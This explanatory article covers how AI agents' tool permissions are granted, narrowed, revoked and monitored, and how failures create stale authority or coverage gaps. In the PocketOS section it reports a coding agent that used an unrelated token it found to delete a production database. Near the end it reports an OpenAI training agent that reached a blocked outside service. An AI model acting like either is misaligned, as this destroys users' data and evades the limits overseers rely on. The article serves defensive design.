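# How AI agents' tool permissions are granted, withdrawn and handed over when components fail

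## What is a tool permission, and which components does it depend on?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any outside system that accepts the agent's requests, such as a database, an email account or a supplier's ordering service. Each request is a tool call, and the change it makes in the world or in stored data is its effect. A tool permission, or grant, is a recorded right for a named agent to make certain tool calls. Its scope specifies which tools and data the agent may use, in what amounts and for how long.

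Organisations have managed permissions for human users and ordinary programs for decades, but agents make this harder because nobody writes down their steps in advance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that the user states a goal and the agent chooses the operations as it gathers information. Two routes to the same goal may touch different data and need different permissions. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without tools can only suggest steps, which a person then carries out one by one. That person was also a safeguard, because a person who loses authority mid-task stops, while an agent with no way to escalate carries on, as the Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* notes. An agent's permission therefore needs machinery to issue, check and end it,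 and every part of that machinery can fail.

### One tool call, from request to effect

The example here is an invented warehouse whose restocking agent makes two tool calls a second. Most calls read stock levels, and some place orders of up to $500 each with suppliers. The agent has one sub-agent, which orders packaging. Giving the sub-agent part of the agent's own permission is called delegation. A controller is the program or person currently entitled to direct an agent and its permissions. Two programs can fill this role at the warehouse. The main controller sets the agent's targets, and a standby should take over if the main controller fails. A human purchasing officer approves larger orders and can withdraw the agent's right to buy.

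Suppose printer paper runs low. The model, whose input includes descriptions of the available tools, produces a short structured text that names the ordering tool, the item, the quantity and a total of $320. This text does not itself place the order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model's output is only a proposal, which other components use as an input to their decision. Software around the model turns the text into a request and attaches a token, a piece of data that proves the agent holds a permission. The token came from the issuer, the service that creates permissions and records their withdrawal.

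The request then reaches the gateway, which every tool call passes through. The gateway holds the request and queries the permission checker, the service that decides whether to allow the call. The checker verifies that the permission covers this tool, that $320 is within the limit, that the permission has not expired, and that the officer has not withdrawn it. If all these conditions are met, the gateway forwards the request and the supplier's system books the order. This booking is the effect. A confirmation is then sent back and added to the text from which the model chooses its next action.

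Security engineers call the checker the policy decision point and the gateway the policy enforcement point. The Decentralized Identity Foundation argues for separating the two. A separate gateway can reject malformed requests before they reach the checker, and investigators can later compare the checker's decisions with the gateway's actions.

These roles have counterparts in deployed systems. Many tools now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to other systems. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. MCP takes its permission roles from OAuth, a web standard for delegated access. According to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), an authorization server acts as the issuer in the July 2026 version of MCP. It issues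 short-lived tokens, each valid for only one tool server.

The gateway's position affects what it can check and how easily a call can bypass it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish six positions, from a guard right beside the model to a check inside the service that carries out the request. A guard beside the model has access to the task, so it could compare an order for paper with the officer's instruction to buy paper, but a call that takes another path avoids it. The supplier's own check is much harder to bypass, but it can often use only the identity of whoever holds the token. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers.

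A permission can also lose its limits as it passes between components. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The issuer turns this into a token that means only "may send mail". The mail service validates the token correctly, but would also deliver the summary to Bob. In the warehouse, the $500 limit holds only if the token carries it to a component that applies it, or if the checker applies it before the order leaves.

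A gateway can't rely on a good token alone. As Zhou and Zhang observe, another agent may already have spent the amount that the task allows, an earlier attempt at the same purchase may have gone through, or someone may have revoked the grant, meaning withdrawn the permission before it would have expired. None of these facts is written in the token, so somebody has to keep current records and the gateway needs a live connection to them, a dependency that causes most of the trouble.

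### What can fail

When two parts of a program run on one machine and the machine fails, they stop together. AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems*, an account by an Amazon engineer, explains that when the parts run on separate machines, the client, server and network fail independently. The warehouse can therefore end up half working in quite a few ways.

| What fails | What carries on | What goes wrong |
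|---|---|---|
| The issuer is down | The agent can use the tokens it already has | The officer can neither grant a new permission nor record a withdrawal |
| The permission checker is down | The model keeps proposing calls | The gateway gets no answer and has to refuse every call (fail closed) or let calls through (fail open) |
| The gateway misses updates | Calls and checks run as usual | The gateway applies old rules, including ones the officer has changed |
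| The main controller crashes | Agent and sub-agent keep running | Nobody directs them until the standby takes over |
| The purchasing officer does not answer | Orders up to $500 go through | Larger orders wait, and nobody can confirm that the old instructions still hold |
| The agent itself degrades | All the permission machinery is healthy | Bad orders pass every check |
| A supplier accepts an order and goes silent | Every other supplier is reachable | The order may exist, but no confirmation arrives |

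The third row applies only to gateways that keep a copy of recent decisions to save time, because a gateway that queried the checker on every call would have no old rules to apply. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agent actions, permits such copies as long as they don't compromise the freshness of the policy. A gateway that has lost contact with the issuer may not be able to tell whether its copy meets that condition, because it would also receive no updates if nothing had changed.

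A controller crash is worse when there are sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a case in which someone terminates a supervising agent while its sub-agents keep running, invisible and ungoverned. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts from the fact that stopping a program on one machine does not by itself end the permissions the program has passed on.

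The table includes the officer because a person is a component too. The Decentralized Identity Foundation uses the term "subject agency state" for whether the person behind a delegation can still authorize, redirect, revoke or validate an action at the moment it happens. According to its draft, current authorization frameworks have no signal for this. A lack of objections doesn't show whether the officer is asleep or has left the company.

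The hardest failure to notice is when the agent itself gets worse, because no component of the permission system has broken. Say the warehouse's software vendor replaces the model, and the new one mistakes a case of twelve for a single item. It orders twelve cases for $480 when one would do, and the checker approves the order because it is below the $500 limit. Someone granted that permission because they trusted the old model. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) addresses agents whose models or execution environments change while earlier authorizations are still outstanding. Shajari proposes tying an agent's authority to the evidence that currently supports it, so that the authority shrinks when the evidence no longer applies. The tests so far use a simulated broker in a trading scenario, not a working business.

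### Why a timeout cannot identify the failure

Most of these failures first appear as a missing reply. In a crash, a process that was working correctly stops for good. A slow process is still working and will answer, perhaps in a minute. When a connection breaks, both sides keep running but messages between them are lost. The waiting side usually handles a missing reply with a timeout, a fixed period after which it stops waiting. The timeout shows only that no answer came in time, not why.

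Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) studied this difficulty in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, where processes must agree on a single yes or no. They assumed no shared clocks and no limit on how slowly a process may run or how long a message may take, so one process cannot tell whether another has died or is just very slow. They proved that under these assumptions no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process may die unannounced, even though the network delivers every message correctly. The assumptions are severe, and the paper says the result does not show that such problems have no solution in practice. Real networks have clocks and typical delays, so a timeout is a reasonable but fallible way to guess that a process has died.

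*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes a way to get better guesses. Every process regularly sends an "is alive" message, now usually called a heartbeat. If a process goes too long without receiving another's heartbeat, it adds that process to a list of suspects. If a heartbeat then arrives, it takes the other process off the list and allows it more time in future. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) considers it acceptable to suspect a healthy process for a while, because its status can return to "alive" with the next message. That is fine if only the list changes, but less so if the standby controller has taken charge of the warehouse in the meantime, because taking a name off the list does not undo the orders that followed from the suspicion.

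A report that a component is healthy can also go out of date. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) points out that a process may fail immediately after the exchange of messages that showed it to be healthy. A heartbeat from the main controller therefore proves only that the controller was running when it sent the heartbeat.

An agent faces the same limit when a supplier doesn't reply. AWS breaks a single request and reply into eight steps, including delivering the request, updating the server's records and delivering the reply, and each can fail separately. If the order for paper is lost on its way to the supplier, no order exists, but if only the confirmation is lost on its way back, the order exists and the paper will arrive. The agent receives nothing in either case, and AWS tells its engineers to treat the result as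 unknown unless the connection was explicitly refused, because then the request cannot have got through. Zhou and Zhang conclude that an item the agent may have bought should keep counting against the task's limit until the service confirms what happened.

### Stale authority and coverage gaps

Stale authority is a permission that some component still accepts after it has been withdrawn. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, uses the term "stale-authority failure" for an action that goes ahead after the conditions of its approval have changed. This can happen in the warehouse without any attack. Suppose the officer discovers that a supplier has tripled its prices and withdraws the agent's right to order. The issuer records the withdrawal at once, but the gateway has lost its connection and works from its copy for another 30 seconds. The agent makes 60 calls in that time,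 all allowed by its token. Most are probably harmless reads, but 60 orders at the limit would cost $30,000.

Faster updates shrink this window but don't close it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation describes a race between using a permission and revoking it as unavoidable, because the two messages start in different places and either can arrive first. But a designer can require the gateway to obtain the current state before it acts.

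That requirement creates the other danger, a coverage gap, which is a period when no one is both permitted and able to do necessary work. Suppose the gateway now refuses any order for which it cannot get a fresh answer, and the checker goes down on a Friday evening. *Faramesh* specifies this behaviour, with denial as the default if the deciding component crashes, times out or loses its connection. The gateway then blocks every order, not just stale ones, and if the officer isn't answering, the shelves empty over the weekend. This is a nuisance for a warehouse that sells stationery, but for one that supplies a hospital it could be far worse than a few overpriced orders.

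Controllers involve the same choice. Suppose the standby takes over after 10 seconds without a heartbeat, and the main controller, overloaded but still running, pauses for 12 seconds. When it resumes, two controllers are directing purchases, and each may order $500 of the same paper. A five-minute timeout would have prevented this, but it would also leave the agent without direction for five minutes, or 600 tool calls, after a real crash. A longer timeout means fewer false takeovers but longer gaps, so the right value depends on how often the main controller stalls and how harmful each minute without direction is.

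Chandra and Toueg mention an early system, Isis, that made a process crash if it wrongly suspected that the process had already crashed. This prevents two controllers from running at once, but it shuts down a healthy one. The shutdown order also may not arrive if a broken connection caused the suspicion. A lease is a permission that expires unless its holder renews it in time. It avoids the need for a shutdown order, but it can also expire while the controller holding it is still able to continue.

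Computer scientists have long distinguished safety, meaning that nothing wrong happens, from liveness, meaning that the work eventually gets done. Chandra and Toueg regard it as a merit of their approach that an algorithm with a badly misbehaving failure detector may lose liveness and never decide, but still won't make a wrong decision. Preferring safety to liveness is often right for a database. In the warehouse, lost liveness is a coverage gap, and whether waiting is safe depends on the goods.

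The balance between allowing and denying a call can differ even for the same agent. Reading stock levels for a minute after permission is withdrawn usually does little harm, but placing orders for that minute may be expensive. The Decentralized Identity Foundation recommends denying by default when a check cannot finish. It accepts continuing where denial would do more harm, as in emergency access, if somebody has designed and justified the exception beforehand. Somebody also has to look deliberately for gaps in which nobody has permission to act, because a missed order may go unnoticed until stock runs out, while an order placed under stale authority leaves a record with the supplier.

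## How are permissions granted and kept narrow?

The damage from withdrawing a permission late is limited by what the permission allowed. The warehouse could lose $30,000 in 30 seconds because the restocking agent's grant limited the size of each order but not the number of orders. A narrower grant would have reduced the loss, but it would also have run out sooner, perhaps while the shelves still needed filling. Whoever writes a grant therefore has to choose between stale authority and coverage gaps even before any component fails.

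### How an agent obtains a token

With OAuth, the purchasing officer can give the agent's software limited access to a supplier's ordering tool without handing over a password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how to do this for tools that agents reach over the web. WorkOS describes this July 2026 revision as current in September 2026.

1. The agent's software calls the ordering tool without a token. The tool refuses, and its reply gives the address of a file about the tool. The reply should also name the scopes that the call needs, such as `orders:write`.
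2. The software reads the file to find out which issuer serves this tool, then fetches the issuer's own description.
3. The software identifies itself to the issuer. In the preferred method its ID is a web address, where the issuer finds a short description of the program.
4. The software invents a random secret and opens the issuer's page in the officer's browser. The request carries the scopes, the address of the ordering tool and a scrambled form of the secret.
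5. The officer approves. The issuer sends a one-time code back through the browser, normally with its own name attached, and the software stops if the name differs from the issuer it chose.
6. The software sends the issuer the code and the original secret, and receives an access token. Someone who copied the code on its way through the browser can't use it without the secret.
7. The software attaches the token to every request it makes to the ordering tool.

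The ordering tool must reject tokens that the issuer made for other tools, and must not pass tokens on. The issuer may also supply a refresh token, which the software can later swap for a new access token without asking the officer again. The swap needs the issuer, so if the issuer goes down, the agent can work only until its current token expires. Switching to a different issuer doesn't restore access immediately, because Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a program to register again when its authorization server changes.

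This procedure can make permissions wider than the work needs in two ways. First, if the tool's refusal names no scopes, the software asks for every scope that the tool lists. The list should contain only the basics, but that depends on whoever runs the tool. Second, when a call needs more than the current token covers, the software makes a "step-up" request for the new scopes together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent that needs to change a delivery address once may therefore keep the right to change addresses for as long as it can renew its token.

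MCP also leaves authorization optional. A tool that runs on the agent's own machine usually takes its credentials from the environment, and what the agent can access then depends on which credentials happen to be there.

Suppose the agent now wants its sub-agent to order packaging. If the agent handed over its own token, the sub-agent could do everything the agent can. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, lets the agent request a narrower token instead. The agent sends its token to the issuer and names the tool and scopes the new token should cover. It can also send a second token that identifies the sub-agent. If the issuer's policy permits the exchange, the issuer returns a token for packaging orders only. The new token can record both the officer, whose authority it carries, and the sub-agent that will use it.

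The standard leaves it to the issuer to ensure that the new token is narrower. The issuer also needs a rule about who may pass on which permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls such rules meta-permissions and observes that an agent competent to do a job may be a poor judge of whether another agent can be trusted with it.

### What a token still allows when the issuer is unreachable

Tokens differ in how the gateway verifies them, and the difference matters most during an outage.

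A signed token contains its limits and expiry time, along with the issuer's digital signature over them. The gateway keeps a copy of the issuer's public key, so it can verify the token without contacting the issuer. A looked-up token is a random string, which the gateway sends to the issuer to check whether the token is active and what it covers.

A capability token of the kind considered here has limits that any holder can tighten without contacting anybody. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, do this with a chain of keyed checksums. The issuer takes a secret key K and computes a checksum of the token's identifier:

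`s0 = HMAC(K, identifier)`

To narrow the token, the agent writes down a further limit and uses the old checksum as the key for a new one:

`s1 = HMAC(s0, "packaging suppliers only")`

The agent gives its sub-agent the identifier, the added limit and s1, but keeps s0. The gateway, which knows K, can recompute the whole chain and see that it ends in s1. The sub-agent can add further limits in the same way, but it can't remove the packaging limit without s0, which nobody can feasibly compute from s1. The gateway must hold the secret K, so anyone who breaks into it can create tokens at will. Later designs avoid this by replacing K with public-key signatures.

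| Token | What the agent can still do without the issuer | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Signed token | Use the token until it expires | Renewal, and any narrower token for a sub-agent |
| Looked-up token | Nothing, unless the gateway accepts a recent stored answer | Every other call |
| Capability token | Use the token until it expires, and narrow it for a sub-agent | Renewal, and anything wider |

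A gateway that can operate without contacting the issuer may also keep accepting a permission after it has been withdrawn, so the outage behaviour in the middle column comes with slower revocation.

The mathematics of narrowing guarantees only that a limit stays in place. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a research system that combines Macaroons with a step that chooses the scope by its meaning. They note that this choice may depend on a model. If the model picks too wide a scope at the start, every later token can be validly narrower than the original and still be too wide.

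### What limits a grant can carry

"May place orders" is a poor permission. The officer could instead write the following grant for the restocking agent, and a separate one for reading stock levels.

| Limit | The agent's grant | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The restocking agent, on the purchasing officer's authority | The issuer, when it creates the token |
| Tool | Place an order; no access to account or payment settings | The supplier's ordering tool |
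| Resource | Four approved suppliers, and only items on the reorder list | The gateway |
| Amount | $500 per order and $3,000 in total | The gateway for each order, the permission checker for the total |
| Time | 24 hours from 8 a.m. on Monday | The expiry time in the token |
| Number of uses | 10 orders | A counter at the permission checker |
| Purpose | Refill items whose recorded stock is below the reorder level | The permission checker, which compares the order with the stock records |
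| Delegation | Packaging orders up to $100 each, to the packaging sub-agent, which may delegate nothing further | The issuer, or a limit added to a capability token |

Purpose is the hardest of these to enforce because no program can test whether an order serves what the officer had in mind. The grant is instead tied to a fact that the checker can look up. The checker can't rely on the agent's explanation as evidence, since a malicious document that the agent has read could have supplied both the order and the reason for it.

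The limit on uses matters most when a withdrawal arrives late. Suppose the agent malfunctions and spends every call on a $500 order. At two calls a second, the most it can spend after the officer withdraws the grant is

`loss ≤ min(2 × delay in seconds, orders left) × $500`

Without a cap, an hour's delay in withdrawing the permission costs up to $3.6 million. With ten orders left, the loss stops at $5,000 after five seconds, however long the withdrawal takes. The $3,000 cap on the total stops it sooner, after six orders.

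This only works if the gateway can reach the counter during the outage. If the counter is kept at an issuer that the gateway can't reach, the gateway has to either refuse every order or let orders through uncounted. If three gateways each keep their own count, the agent may be able to place 30 orders under a grant for ten. The count also has to be tied to the grant rather than to a particular token, or each renewal would reset it to zero.

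The same cap limits how long legitimate work can continue. If the warehouse normally places six orders a day, ten orders cover an ordinary day with four to spare. A grant meant to last a weekend without the issuer would need a later expiry time and perhaps 20 orders, which would double the possible loss from $5,000 to $10,000 unless the $3,000 total stayed in place. The officer has to weigh longer operation against the larger possible loss, but can work out both before choosing.

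### How a shared budget can be overspent

A checker can assess every call correctly and still let total spending exceed the limit. Suppose $2,600 of the $3,000 limit has been spent when the agent proposes a $320 paper order and the sub-agent proposes a $100 order for boxes at the same moment. The checker compares each order separately with the remaining $400 and approves both, bringing the total to $3,020. That is only $20 over, but if ten sub-agents each proposed a $100 order alongside the agent's, the total could reach $3,920.

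Retries can cause this even with only one agent. If the confirmation for the paper order gets lost, the agent may send the order again. The checker approves the second order because $320 is within the limit, and the warehouse gets twice as much paper as intended.

Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on authorization for agents, name limits on combined actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps in the field. Some research systems keep budgets. According to Zhou and Zhang, ToolFence checks calls against assigned budgets, and Bounded Agents records a session's history and spending so that it can refuse forbidden combinations. Bounded Agents' guarantee for combined actions assumes that the system admits calls one at a time, and that assumption fails in the example of the paper and the boxes.

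The usual remedy is to reserve the money before the order leaves. The checker maintains one rule:

`spent + reserved ≤ $3,000`

When the paper order arrives, the checker tests the rule and reserves $320 in one indivisible step, so no other request can be processed in between. That leaves $80 available, so the box order has to wait. If the supplier confirms the paper order, the $320 moves from reserved to spent. If the supplier rejects it, the money becomes available again. If nobody knows what happened, the reservation stays. A retry uses the same order number and reservation as the first attempt. The supplier must recognise that number too, because the reservation protects the budget but can't stop the supplier from shipping twice.

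A reservation needs a checker that both agents can reach. In case the connection breaks, the officer can divide the budget in advance, with $2,400 for the agent and $600 for the sub-agent, each counted at its own gateway. Neither can then spend the other's share, even if the gateways lose contact with each other and with the issuer. But the sub-agent may run out of money for boxes while $1,500 of the agent's share is unused. This will happen more often with smaller shares.

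### The PocketOS deletion

Limiting how many times an agent can use a permission limits the damage only if each use can do limited damage. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database to one call in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, have both given public accounts.

By Crane's account, a coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credentials problem during a routine task in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the volume. The volume held the production data, and Railway stored the volume's backups with it, so the deletion erased both in nine seconds. Crane wrote that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and that nothing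 had warned him it could also delete volumes. He blamed Railway for not scoping tokens more narrowly and for an interface that deleted data without asking for confirmation, and Cursor for safeguards that failed.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described the token as fully permissioned. He said the customer's agent used it to call an old interface that lacked the delay Railway applies to deletions elsewhere. Railway recovered the data and changed that interface to delay deletions too.

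The two accounts differ over who should have prevented the deletion, but in both, the token could delete a volume. Limiting the token to ten uses, or even one, would not have prevented the deletion. If the token had been restricted to domains, Railway would have rejected the call, whatever the agent had decided to do. Railway's change leaves the permission as wide as before but gives people time to reverse the effect. That is valuable where reversal is possible, but not every kind of effect can be delayed.

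The incident also shows a limit of narrow grants, because PocketOS's agent found a credential it hadn't been granted. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that withholding credentials should still work as agents improve, since an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received. That argument covers only the credentials the system withholds. Withholding them protects the warehouse only if the agent can't read files where people have left tokens, or if every tool refuses requests that haven't come through the gateway.

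### Grants that end with the task

Security engineers have wanted permissions fitted to single tasks since the 1970s. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping* explains that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could set up a person's access anew for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. In practice, agents' access tends to widen instead. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a team that gives an agent a broad read role because it is quick. Later the agent has to repair what it finds, and the team adds a wider role instead of redesigning the old one.

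*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies permissions that remain after the part of a task that needed them is finished. Unlike stale authority, lingering authority has not yet been withdrawn. The paper's control program, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent and its tools and tries to end each permission when it is no longer needed.

In the paper's example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it over into a second. A written contract lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, what stays forbidden, and which events end a later grant. At first the agent can use only the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, PORTICO finds a matching rule and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and that grant. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's list of options and rejects any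 further use of it. PORTICO acts only on events from trusted sources, such as tests it launched itself, so permissions don't change when the model merely announces that the subtask is complete.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never ended them. Both versions finished the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse the old permission, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In a separate test, PORTICO blocked all six forbidden writes and the other version allowed all six. The design nearly guarantees these results, since the two versions differ only in whether grants end. The tests confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often an agent in ordinary use would try to reuse an old permission.

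Another experiment placed tempting but forbidden resources within the agent's reach. With a fixed list of allowed tools, the agent still broke the contract in 82% of runs, while PORTICO prevented every breach. PORTICO enforced the same contract that the scorer used to count breaches, so the result depends on somebody having written a good contract. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long writing one takes. On 14 tasks from real software projects, the agent committed no forbidden act under any of the systems, even with full access, so those runs can't show whether the restrictions improved safety.

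Microsoft is bringing the idea into a commercial product with Dynamic Permissions, which it announced in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026), Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the authority that an approved task needs, for as long as the task needs it. The authority can shrink when the task changes, and company-wide rules prevent an agent from obtaining access that its user lacks. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* adds that an agent would start with no standing permission.

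A companion feature, Dynamic Conditional Access, adjusts permissions as an agent's estimated risk changes. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can still read data after the system blocks it from writing. This partial restriction would be useful in the warehouse, because the agent could still report which shelves are emptying while somebody else places the orders. However, the feature needs a risk estimate that is correct and available when needed, which adds another component that can fail.

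### What narrow grants cost

One objection to narrow permissions is that the agent keeps asking for more. The warehouse agent makes 7,200 calls an hour. If only 1% of them needed the officer's approval, the officer would get 72 requests an hour and, at 30 seconds each, spend 36 minutes of every hour on them. An officer with that workload will soon approve requests without reading them. This approval fatigue can leave the warehouse less protected than a broader grant with a few serious reviews would.

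The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification warns that badly chosen scopes may require frequent user interaction, and tells tools to request everything an operation needs at once instead of one scope after another. Other designs involve the officer only in unusual cases. Janus, described by Zhou and Zhang, applies standing rules first and sends only the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. The officer might allow all orders of listed items from known suppliers and review only new suppliers. Even then, human review is a weak final safeguard. Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, as quoted in Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, calls overreliance on it "a systemic risk", partly because the system an attacker would target is often the one that decides whether to ask a person. The report also found that companies rarely revoke the access their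 agents accumulate, so leaving grants broad is hardly a safe alternative.

Narrow permissions can also block work. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 37 coding tasks, many of which needed resources beyond the initial grant. An agent held to that grant succeeded in only 21% of runs. When it could request the additional permissions in the contract, it completed 161 of 185 runs, or 87%. With a fixed, broader list of permissions, it completed 180 of 185, but it strayed outside its contract in about 8% of those runs. In a further set of 42 combinations of task and model, the agent completed 31 when grants ended with their subtask and all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some of the failures occurred because the contract closed a grant too early, others because the model didn't request a new one.

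The agent therefore recovered most of the lost work once it could request more permissions. But the narrow grant then depends on whatever answers the requests. If PORTICO's granting function failed while its other checks kept running, the agent would have roughly the permissions that produced the 21%. The warehouse faces the same problem whenever the issuer is down and the agent needs something outside its current grant. To prepare, the officer can include in the initial grant the few actions that must continue during an outage, such as reordering essential stock from one known supplier, and leave the rest to requests.

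## How is a permission withdrawn, and how long can the agent still act?

When the purchasing officer withdraws the restocking agent's right to order, the issuer updates its record, but the gateway keeps accepting the agent's token until the token expires or the gateway receives notice of the withdrawal. Companies have four main ways to make the gateway stop accepting the token, and each stops working under a different kind of failure.

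### Expiry, revocation, lookup and events

The simplest mechanism is expiry. The issuer writes an end time into the token, and the gateway checks it against its own clock at every call. The permission ends without any message having to arrive, even if the issuer and the officer are both unreachable. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends time-bound credentials to companies without a kill switch, so that their agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

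Expiry is slow, though. If the officer withdraws a 15-minute token just after the agent has renewed it, the agent can use it for almost the whole 15 minutes. Shorter tokens reduce this delay, but they make the agent depend more on the issuer. With five-minute tokens, a six-minute outage at the issuer is certain to interrupt the work. A permission can also outlast its planned end. If the withdrawal never reached the issuer, the agent's software keeps exchanging its refresh token for a new access token every 15 minutes, and the permission lasts all weekend. A gateway whose clock runs five minutes behind will accept every token for five minutes too long.

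The Internet Engineering Task Force's *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009, 2013) provides a way to stop the renewals. The agent's software sends the issuer the token to be cancelled. The issuer checks that the token belongs to that software, cancels it and confirms. If the issuer replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the software must treat the token as still working and can try again later.

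The effect of a revocation request depends on which token the software sends. If the software revokes a refresh token, the issuer should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same approval, provided it can revoke access tokens. If the software revokes only an access token, the standard lets the issuer keep the refresh token valid, and the agent may use it to get a new access token a second later. An officer who works from the issuer's administration page should therefore check that the page's revoke button cancels the refresh token too.

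Revocation changes only the issuer's records. A gateway that verifies signed tokens by itself never consults those records, so it accepts a revoked token until the token expires. According to *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026), the standard acknowledges that some servers may receive an invalidation later than others.

A gateway can avoid this by looking the token up with its issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662, 2015) requires the issuer's reply to include a field called `active`, set to true or false. A gateway that looks the token up for every call will refuse the agent's next call after a withdrawal. But the warehouse agent alone would cause 7,200 lookups an hour, so operators often let the gateway store each answer and reuse it for a while. The standard permits this but warns that the longer answers are stored, the longer a revoked token stays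 usable. If the issuer doesn't reply to a lookup, the gateway has to allow or refuse the call without an answer.

The issuer can also announce changes without waiting for a lookup. The OpenID Foundation, an industry body for identity standards, publishes the Shared Signals Framework, which defines how a sender delivers a stream of signed messages to a receiver, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines the messages, such as "session revoked". The issuer can send each message straight away for the receiver to confirm (push delivery), or the receiver can collect waiting messages at intervals (polling).

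Push is fast and needs no traffic when nothing changes, but without regular traffic, a lost message is hard to notice. The sender can repeat a message until the receiver confirms it. Even then, the message can get lost between the receiver and the gateways that depend on the receiver. Liu and colleagues' experiments focus on this last step.

A cautious design combines events, for speed, with short-lived tokens as a backup. The time for which the gateway accepts a withdrawn permission then has two limits:

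`stale time ≤ min(time left on the token, delivery time + cache time)`

This holds if the clocks are right and the issuer has stopped renewing the token. If the withdrawal message never arrives, only the token's expiry ends the permission.

### How delay turns into tool calls

The stale time starts when the issuer records the withdrawal, but the agent may have been doing damage for hours by then. The full delay starts at the first harmful call and has four parts. Detection lasts until a person or program notices the call, and decision lasts from then until someone with the authority orders the withdrawal. Delivery is how long the order takes to reach the permission checker or gateway. Cached permission is how long the gateway then keeps using an old answer or token.

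`calls ≤ calls per second × (detection + decision + delivery + cached permission)`

At two calls a second, a 15-minute token leaves room for up to 1,800 calls after the withdrawal, and a 35-second cache for up to 70. Suppose the agent starts buying at triple the usual price on Monday morning:

| Part of the delay | What happens at the warehouse | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An hourly spending report reveals the overpriced orders | Up to 7,200 |
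| Decision | The officer comes out of a meeting 20 minutes later and withdraws the permission | 2,400 |
| Delivery | The withdrawal takes three seconds to reach the permission checker | 6 |
| Cached permission | The gateway reuses a stored answer for up to 35 seconds | Up to 70 |

The total is 9,676 calls. If the warehouse relied on 15-minute signed tokens instead, a single wait of up to 15 minutes would replace the last two rows, and the total would rise to 11,400. The cache therefore allows about 15% fewer calls than the tokens would. A spending report every ten minutes would prevent 6,000 calls, more than half. Most of the calls only read stock levels, and the grant's $3,000 limit would cap the purchases. An agent that edits customer records may have no such limit.

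Better revocation mechanisms shorten only the last two parts. The permission is still valid during detection and decision, so every check approves the agent's calls. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that uses a real employee's login to pay a vendor twice. To security software, this looks like an authorised user carrying out an authorised task.

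### How long detection and decision took at OpenAI

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows how long these two parts can last. An agent in a training run contacted an outside service that its restrictions should have blocked. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, which cites the company's report, the monitoring system detected this about 15 minutes later. A human reviewer began work three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

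Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) counts the two and a half hours from the alert, which would make the total about 165 minutes instead of 150. It also reports that an automatic shutdown system should have ended the run but failed. According to Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, engineers had to stop the run by hand. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training again and set out to improve security measures that had proved insufficient.

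Between 132 and 147 minutes therefore passed after the reviewer had started. None of these reports separates the time spent reaching a decision from the time spent carrying it out. At the warehouse's call rate, the whole delay, including the time before the reviewer started, would allow between 18,000 and 19,800 calls, against 70 for the 35-second cache. The comparison is loose because OpenAI was stopping a training run, not withdrawing a token. Still, monitoring worked within minutes, a person responded almost at once, and most of the delay came afterwards.

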